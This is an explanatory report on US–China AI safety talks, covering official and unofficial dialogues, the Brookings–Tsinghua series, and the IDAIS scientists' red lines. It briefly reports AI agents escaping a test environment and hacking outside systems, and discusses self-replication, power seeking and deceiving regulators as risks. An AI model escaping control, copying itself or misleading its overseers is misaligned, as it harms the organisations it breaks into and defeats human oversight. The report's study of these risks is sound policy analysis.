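# US–China talks on AI safety: unofficial dialogues, limits on governments, and the race between the two countries

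## Who talks to whom, and about which risks

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and together account for most advances in the field (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Since 2023 the two governments have talked on and off about the technology's risks. Scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries have also discussed them, in more technical detail but with less authority. The talks take place amid a rivalry in which the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, China objects, and both governments regard a lead in AI as a matter of national security.

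The subject raises three questions: what the talks do beyond producing statements, what keeps the governments from going further, and whether each country speeds up its AI development because it does not know how far the other has got. Beliefs about who is ahead may affect the talks as well as the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with Beijing (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

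### Frontier AI, AGI and "super intelligence"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change from month to month. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence usually means a further, still theoretical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*.

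US government documents of late 2026 use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing federal definition of "artificial intelligence", roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. That definition would include a program that recommends films. A week before signing the order, Trump argued at the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also gives his science adviser 60 days to propose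 a new legal definition, so the meaning may narrow.

The dialogue agreed that autumn has two names. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", and said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Neither name limits the dialogue to hypothetical machines far beyond human ability.

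### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, and only there can anyone make a promise on a state's behalf, whether about a hotline, a trade rule or a limit on weapons. But officials have to keep to their governments' positions, and the talks stop when relations worsen. The US and Chinese governments held an official round on AI in May 2024, then went more than two years without another. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology moved (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

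Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff. The participants can discuss technical details and try out ideas that no ministry would endorse, then drop them without embarrassment, but they cannot commit anyone. One series of scientists' meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a statement in Beijing with "red lines" for AI systems, including autonomous replication and deceiving regulators. The statement does not bind any government. Any influence Track 2 has comes through individuals. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of Henry Kissinger, who discussed AI risks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2023, decades after leaving office as US secretary of state.

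In Track 1.5 talks, some serving officials join the unofficial participants, usually in a private capacity. They can listen, test how the other side reacts to a proposal and take it back to their ministries. Nothing they say is binding, and their own government can reject a proposal at the first internal meeting even if it was well received in the talks.

Unofficial talks matter more for AI than they would for a technology that governments build themselves. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments hold the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Track 2 talks give Chinese and American experts one of their few chances to compare what they know, but they are getting harder to arrange. Xiao reports that direct contact between researchers is increasingly limited,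 and recommends online platforms or meetings in third countries, where participants need not fear that a good-faith technical discussion will make later travel more difficult. Xiao's own centre takes part in such dialogues and has an interest in their survival, but the gap between expertise and authority exists in both countries regardless.

### Risks that both governments name

At the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023, the US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could do catastrophic harm. Governments sign many declarations, so it helps to look at what each country tells its own public. Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, deliberately excluding international declarations. They coded each passage by the risks it mentions and graded how far the two countries'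 views overlapped. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy.

The study is good evidence that the two countries share a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they share priorities. One of the areas of strong overlap was how much users get to know about a system, which has little to do with bioweapons. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied a good part of the American material. Chinese documents outnumbered American ones by about two to one. The team settled coding disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently its members coded.

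According to Xiao, the executive order and memorandum on AI security that the Trump administration issued in June 2026 cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military applications and malicious use. In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. Three classes of risk recur in these official statements and in the talks.

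Most proposals start with misuse by non-state actors. A criminal gang might use an AI agent to break into the software that runs a power grid, or someone without scientific training might use a model to help make a biological weapon. Both examples are hypothetical, but either country could be the victim and neither would gain. Xiao sees this as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests that the two governments agree on protected categories of infrastructure and on voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both regard as unacceptable. Joint work against telecommunications and online fraud offers a modest precedent. Xi said in November 2026 that it had brought good results, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Cooperation against cyberattacks on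 infrastructure will be harder, because both states run hacking operations that a list of forbidden techniques would also restrict.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. A real case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents also hacked into other sites, including an Australian government data portal. A model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face incident. Xiao takes this as a demonstration of why international cooperation matters, but the model is open, meaning anyone can download and run it, and its use required no contact between the governments. The case does show that an accident at one company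 can affect outside organisations, including a foreign government, before anyone has decided whom to contact.

Military AI could cause escalation if one side mistakes a machine's error for an attack. A false warning, a misidentified target or a cyber operation that no one ordered could leave the other side little time to work out whether it was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raises this risk in relation to the OpenAI hacks. He says it is unclear how either government would have assured the other that no attack was under way if the agents had entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

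The leaders' statements have gone further on this risk than on any other. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. After the November 2026 summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That wording comes from one official in a television interview, and nobody has said which actions count as major. According to the Chinese reports of the meeting, Xi spoke of human control over AI in general.

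The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Xiao draws on, divides the risks differently, into misuse, malfunction and "systemic risks". Xiao puts effects on children, jobs and education in the last category and thinks they may be the least politically sensitive topics. That is plausible, but each country can protect its own children and retrain its own workers without the other's consent, so an agreement on these topics would achieve less.

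### Subjects on which their interests conflict

In all three classes of shared risk, each country is better off if the other avoids the accident. Advanced chips are the opposite case, because US controls exist to keep the most capable hardware out of China, and Beijing loses when they work. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The governments have also kept such matters out of their trade talks. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Board of Trade that emerged from the May 2026 summit appears to be for "non-sensitive goods", which excludes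 semiconductors, AI, military technology and export controls.

In a memo around the time of the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The United States and China are divided over surveillance for a different reason, which is that they disagree about what a state may do to the people it governs. Better engineering will not settle that. Privacy was the only category in which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap, which is consistent with this disagreement.

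The two governments have both shared and competing interests in military AI. Neither wants a software fault to start a war, but neither wants to give up a faster or more accurate weapon. A promise to keep a human in the decision is easy to make as long as it doesn't restrict the weapons themselves. Limiting what those weapons can do would mean giving up some military capability, and the leaders have announced no such limit.

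### The institutions

On the American side, five bodies recur:

- The White House sets the policy, and Trump conducts the summits himself.
- The Treasury leads on the AI dialogue. Bessent was to head the US delegation, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters.
- The State Department runs diplomacy in general. Both it and the Treasury helped to draft the latest chip restrictions, so the department in charge of the dialogue also had a hand in its main irritant.
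- The Commerce Department writes and administers export controls.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within Commerce, evaluates advanced models. Until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.

China's counterparts do not match these one for one:

- The Foreign Ministry announces what the leaders have agreed and speaks for China on the dialogue.
- The Commerce Ministry responds to US export controls and administers China's own, including those on critical minerals.
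- The Cyberspace Administration regulates online content, algorithms and public generative AI services.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers research policy and has issued ethical guidelines for AI.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from 2025, is a network of Chinese research institutions that represents the country abroad much as a national AI safety institute would.

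Among the unofficial organisations:

- Brookings convenes a dialogue on AI and security with Xiao's centre at Tsinghua.
- The Tsinghua centre, often abbreviated to CISS, studies international security and is the Chinese partner in that dialogue.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, works on AI safety and publishes surveys of the field in China in English.

### Timeline

- November 2023: Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration. Later that month Biden and Xi agree in San Francisco to open a government dialogue on AI, from which Fudan University dates the official process.
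- May 2024: The two governments hold their first round of AI talks, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, which China's Foreign Ministry confirms the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits Washington, and the two sides establish the dialogue and agree to set up the channel for AI incidents.
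- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year, with a fourth meeting expected at the G20 in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

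## Unofficial talks between security experts

Brookings and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, began their track 2 dialogue on AI in national security in 2019, four years before Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The dialogue has continued through the pandemic and two changes of US president. Its participants want to know how each country decides to use AI in weapons and other security systems, and whether both could accept common limits.

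In the spring of 2024, shortly before the first official round, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed what the two teams had agreed on. AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and comply with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and answer for it. This is a modest list for five years of work, and much of it is open to interpretation. For example, "appropriate" oversight could mean that a person approves every shot or only that a person can switch the weapon off.

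### How a dialogue works

An institution in each country usually convenes the talks, and an outside funder pays for them. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that neither government did. The source of the money affects who will listen afterwards. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, advises organisers to avoid funders with party ties or a reputation for being hawkish or dovish. It cites the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear arms control. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money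 came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

The conveners then choose participants. Guest and colleagues recommend people who follow the meeting's rules, can look beyond official positions and have good connections to the institutions the talks are meant to influence. For military subjects, these criteria favour retired officers and officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined one series of talks around 2020, just after leaving the Defense Department. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who speak publicly for the American side of the Brookings dialogue, both used to work in government.

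The two sides generally meet in a third country, so that neither has the symbolic advantage of being host. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both, and advise organisers to check flights and visas, since some scientists missed Pugwash meetings because they lacked visas. They also recommend shared meals and excursions, because informal conversation builds trust. The third country is not always neutral. The ninth Brookings–Tsinghua meeting took place in February 2024 in Munich, and Germany is a US ally.

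Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers can separately choose to keep the guest list secret. This protects people from political attack at home, but an anonymous group has less influence when it publishes something. The list would be secret only from the public, because Guest and colleagues don't think organisers could or should hide attendance from governments.

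#### Scenarios

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is the most detailed public account of what happens at these talks. The meeting took place in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva, and was part of a series that began discussing AI around 2018. DefenseScoop interviewed Shanahan and a former senior US official who wanted to remain anonymous. It did not name the organizers, and it published the story only after the meeting ended.

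In one exercise from the series, involving two imaginary countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country responsible explains that its algorithm went wrong and that it intended no attack. The participants quickly saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this unless the country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. According to the former official, the exercise convinced the Chinese side that general principles would not be enough.

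The group then discussed testing. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its wreckage, so the participants asked what a national investigation would have to include for the other side to trust it, and how a country could show that it had kept the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The Americans went to Thailand intending to finalise proposed standards on this. They planned to take up AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

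In a rougher exchange about acceptable error rates, the former official recalled, a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level" and said this would mean one dead American. The participant may have been joking. The former official also called this man "a Chinese official", so either the description was loose or the meeting was closer to track 1.5 than its label suggests.

#### Glossaries

Shanahan says that the two sides misunderstood each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both had written down their definitions. A Chinese speaker might say "platform" where an American would say "system", and a correct translation did not remove the confusion.

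The Brookings and Tsinghua teams addressed the same problem in their main publication, a glossary. In Munich they discussed the first six entries, which included "lethality", "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They placed the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side, rather than drafting a compromise. Readers can therefore see where the meanings differ, and no participant had to negotiate on a government's behalf. The glossary came out in August 2024 and the teams last updated it in January 2026, according to China Focus. An earlier shared glossary seems to have helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear security, as Guest and colleagues note. A glossary can also prevent an empty deal, in which a state promises to ban autonomous weapons but defines them so narrowly that it gives up nothing.

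#### Reaching officials

Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices and arranged to meet them again afterwards. Much of the other contact with government is informal. One participant, a former official, told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese did something similar. He assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but he did not mind because he thought reports would travel faster that way.

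Government officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, so they rely on outsiders to explore options, Edelman said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast he and Hass recorded at a UN conference on AI and security. He said officials keep "total deniability" and can take up some of the results or walk away.

### What the participants said in Geneva

Edelman had just appeared on stage at the conference with Xiao Qian, his counterpart from Tsinghua. He said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on AI. He described the general state of US–China relations as the main obstacle, which affects even academic meetings on uncontroversial subjects. He listed misuse by non-state actors among the two countries' shared worries. He also found it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the Chinese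 government to keep up, since Americans have said this about their own government for years.

Hass had learned over seven years that progress is "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then progress comes suddenly. He expected the official talks to go the same way.

Chinese participants have also discussed the dialogues from their side. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, a May 2026 podcast from Tsinghua CISS, Xiao talked with two Chinese academics and a director at Alibaba's research institute. Their topics included shared terminology, the risk of building AI into early-warning and command systems, and whether track 2 is "merely talking".

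### Other series, and the count of twelve

Several other series cover AI, though often alongside other subjects:

- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The discussions, which included semiconductors, were off the record, but the participants published National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).
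- CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, on what AI does to international security. The results are in Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).
- A China–US track 1.5 dialogue, which dates from 2023, met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies took part, as did the Asia Society from the American side, and AI was on the agenda with trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

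The scientists' series IDAIS, which produced the "red lines" statement, concentrates on frontier models rather than on military use.

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 track 2 dialogues between China and the West. He did not say which Concordia publication he had used or what qualifies as a dialogue. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts 8 dialogues focused on AI since 2022, across track 1.5 and track 2, of which only 2 dealt mainly with frontier AI safety. The US and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Concordia describes IDAIS as one dialogue although it had already met twice, so the 2024 count appears to be of series rather than individual meetings.

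If the newer figure follows the same method, it counts about a dozen series between China and Western countries, including European ones. The number of US–China series would then be smaller, and the number of meetings much larger. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that track 2 dialogues have multiplied, but the figures of 8 and 12 don't establish growth of exactly half, because Concordia may have changed its definitions in the new edition of its report, published in July 2026 and announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

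### Did the talks shape the nuclear statement?

On 16 November 2024, Politico reported that Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, according to the notes to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk. At least six months earlier, Brookings had announced that its team and Tsinghua's agreed on the same principle. The presidents may have adopted the idea from the experts, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

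The participants' own claims are narrower than that. Brookings says both teams worked discreetly in part to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The participant who spoke to DefenseScoop went further, saying that AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit without track 2, because officials first had to become comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders. This claim is about the decision to start talking, a year before the nuclear statement. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, claims more generally in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that track 2 statements have "informed" later official negotiations, but the two it names are about misuse and loss of control.

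The dates show that the experts were not merely repeating what their presidents had said, but a common cause could still explain why both groups said the same thing. In 2022, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, so the American half of the agreement was existing policy. The governments also had their own channel, since Kimmel mentions an official working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. And the promise required little sacrifice, because it is hard to imagine a president or a general secretary of the Communist Party who would want software to take the decision to use nuclear weapons from him.

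There is also a selection problem, because experts who meet for years discuss many ideas and people remember the one that leaders later adopted. Participants in the Thailand series, for example, worked on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but the two governments have announced no such code.

A smaller effect is still plausible. An American official who knew that well-connected Chinese experts had accepted the principle would have run less risk in proposing it. The public record supports, at most, the claim that the dialogue may have made it easier to reach an agreement that both governments already had reasons to want. Testimony from someone involved in the drafting could change that judgement, but the accounts so far come from people in the dialogues, who naturally hope that their work mattered.

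The influence of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, is easier to trace. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the conference's summary statement, as Guest and colleagues report, so anyone can compare the statement with the agency's text. But those scientists were proposing rules for their own laboratories and did not need a rival country's military to agree.

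### Objections

Critics suspect that the Chinese participants repeat official positions. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than the Americans do, on average, which may limit what they can say and should affect how others interpret it. But they do not think this is a reason to exclude the Chinese participants. Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a comparable position. Ties to the Chinese government are even useful if a dialogue is meant to reach it, and listening to someone defend an official position against detailed questions for two days reveals more than a press release. However, there is little evidence that Chinese participants change their minds, and the story about the imaginary countries comes from an American.

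The same people also tend to come back. Hass and Edelman both speak of seven years in the dialogue. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off between familiar participants, who trust one another and know the rules, and newcomers, who bring new expertise and contacts. The Thailand group took years to sort out its definitions, and would presumably have had to start again if its members had changed each time. The narrow range of expertise is a more serious problem. In 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* found mostly foreign-policy and military experts in these dialogues, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity. That mix suited nuclear arms control better than it suits AI, which private companies build.

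A closed group of experts may also misjudge what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people from track 2 and AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly all of them, whereas the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. This is weak evidence, since there were only thirteen respondents, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals. The former officials may also be too pessimistic because they remember the talks that failed, but they know from experience how good ideas fail inside ministries.

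Leaks are a third worry. Technical people who discuss safety may pass on insights about how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues say this makes institutions reluctant to send anyone, speeds up the most advanced developers, and spreads the know-how to more actors. They suggest that participants agree to avoid technical specifics and focus on concepts. At a security dialogue, the sensitive material would more likely be how a military tests and uses its weapons. The former official told DefenseScoop that the Americans want to convey information, which is a fair answer for prepared messages but does not address accidental disclosures in informal conversation.

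The same study gives a reason to doubt the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as a whole. It advises against dwelling on military applications, because national security encourages people to think about winning, and participants may go home more interested in powerful AI than in safe AI. But that advice was meant for talks on loss of control, where organisers can leave weapons out. A dialogue on accidental escalation has to cover them, and if experts avoid the subject, the two militaries may not discuss a malfunctioning weapon until it has killed someone.

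Governments can also use talks as cover for inaction. Kimmel reports the view of hawkish critics that both governments may have reasons to "talk but do nothing", because talks give them something to announce, make them look responsible and let them put off binding rules. He is writing about official talks, but unofficial ones require even less commitment, since a government can cite them as a sign of goodwill and use the deniability that Edelman values to disown whatever they produce. Kimmel considers these points fair but argues that cooperation on a range of topics would still protect both countries.

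Americans who join these talks often take a personal risk. Participants in Pugwash lost influence at home because they were meeting the enemy, and Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance because it feared being attacked for contact with communists. Others thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with different views of the other country, and perhaps people from third countries, though many of those with strong AI researchers are American allies.

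Pugwash also provides the best available evidence on whether such talks are worth having, but that evidence is mixed. Its organisers believed that scientists could set their national loyalties aside. The historians Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, whom Guest and colleagues quote, found that they could not, but that the belief perhaps helped preserve goodwill through the worst periods. Guest and colleagues also cite research that credits international networks of experts with promoting nuclear arms control. Neither finding identifies the effect of a particular conference.

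Results are no easier to measure today. The jagged progress Hass describes is equally consistent with a dialogue that works slowly and one that has no effect but happens to be meeting when relations improve. One possible check is whether officials use the glossary and the draft testing standards when they negotiate, though even that may be beyond the experts' control. Xiao's centre, Tsinghua CISS, has published the view that unofficial groups have already worked through many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political. If so, another meeting in Munich or Thailand can keep the proposals up to date but cannot make governments willing to adopt them.

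## Scientists' dialogues and their joint statements

Most participants in the Brookings and Thailand dialogues study war and diplomacy. Computer scientists from China and the West began a separate series in 2023. Leading Western researchers had warned for years that future AI could be catastrophic. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, wrote that for most of the five years before August 2024, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared this concern.

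### Oxford and Beijing

In October 2023 four professors convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Russell's research centre, CHAI, organised the meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and FAR.AI, an American safety organisation. Fynn Heide, Guest's co-author on the guide to such dialogues, helped develop the meeting and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

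Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, whose text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, as well as monitor large data centres and require outside audits of frontier developers. They also said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. The statement called for "red lines" but did not say what they should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

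The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red lines. The new signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, and their companies would have to obey the rules. No one from an American AI company signed. The group also proposed that a country's access to world markets should depend on an international audit of its AI regulations.

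According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented the red lines on the second day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this does not commit the officials to anything. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement".

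### The five red lines, and how anyone would know

Most of the lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) limit what a system can do. A model that could carry out a forbidden act would therefore cross one of these lines even if it normally refused. The signatories knew they had not defined the lines precisely enough to test, and called for methods to make them testable before there was a real risk of crossing them.

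The most direct attempt came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report on tests of 18 advanced models against the framework's red lines and early-warning indicators. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the risk categories, which cover some of the Beijing red lines better than others.

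- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and this includes building a new system at least as capable. A test for copying is fairly simple: put the model in a closed network and see whether it gets a working copy to run on another machine. The Shanghai framework covers both self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Improvement is harder to test because engineers already use models to write the code for new ones, and nobody has agreed how little human help is too little. A late finding would be costly here. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated development could speed up dangerous capabilities so much that governments fail to recognise the threats in time.
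- Power seeking. No system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". There is no test for this, since everything depends on "unduly". A trading program that makes its owner rich has gained influence over a market, as the owner intended. The Shanghai categories do not include power seeking. The nearest are manipulation of people and collusion between systems.
- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers can measure the first part by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their work on a harmless substitute task. Such trials exist, but no one has said how large a difference is "substantial". The second part is odd as a rule for software, because the conventions bind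 states.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers can release a model into a simulated network and count what it breaks into, though they have to estimate the losses. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so outside any simulation. Whether they crossed the line depends on what counts as serious, and the statement has no figure.
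- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. A test can show that a model deceives people. It cannot show that a model does not, because a system good enough at deception would pass. A clean result on this line also makes clean results on the other four less reassuring.

Usable tests exist for copying, weapons and cyberattacks, but without agreed thresholds, a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the same result shows that a model has crossed a line.

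### Venice, Shanghai and London

The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute hosted the third meeting in Venice in September 2024. Signatories of the statement included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic; the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and an official of Singapore's media and technology regulator. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the meeting to the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which led to the Pugwash Conferences.

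IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) repeated a phrase from Oxford in its title, but the mechanisms it proposed were new. It asked each state to create an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and asked those authorities to write a worldwide contingency plan together. It added early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Above such a threshold, a developer would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The statement also called for international funds for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims.

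By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists thought one of the dangers had arrived. The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bowman, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's xAI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute that advises the Chinese government and helps set standards.

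The signatories' central claim was that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. Capability means a model can do this if something prompts it to, and propensity means it sometimes does so without prompting. The signatories offered examples and case studies of both. They presented escape from human control as a future danger, for which they saw increasing evidence.

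They made three requests:

- Governments should require developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, to have people attack them in search of weaknesses, and to monitor them before and after release.
- The international community should agree on verifiable red lines for what AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

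Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that much of this echoed earlier meetings. However, the Shanghai red lines concern behaviour, whereas most of the Beijing ones concern ability. A forbidden action is easier to define and to find in a log, and a capable model that behaves well does not automatically breach the rule. But a violation can be detected only after the system has done something wrong, perhaps outside the laboratory. The Oxford signatories had asked in 2023 for AI to be kept under human control, although Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presents the Shanghai text as the first global call for this.

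Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. All four founders attended. The meeting was about misuse, and its statement is far more specific than the earlier ones. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, reproduces the statement in both languages. For the first time, the group named the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. It wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to fix them in a legal compact because it considered voluntary promises inadequate. It also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

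The London group also predicted that within a year, attackers with minimal capacity would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. "Some" is vague, but there should be evidence for or against the prediction by April 2027.

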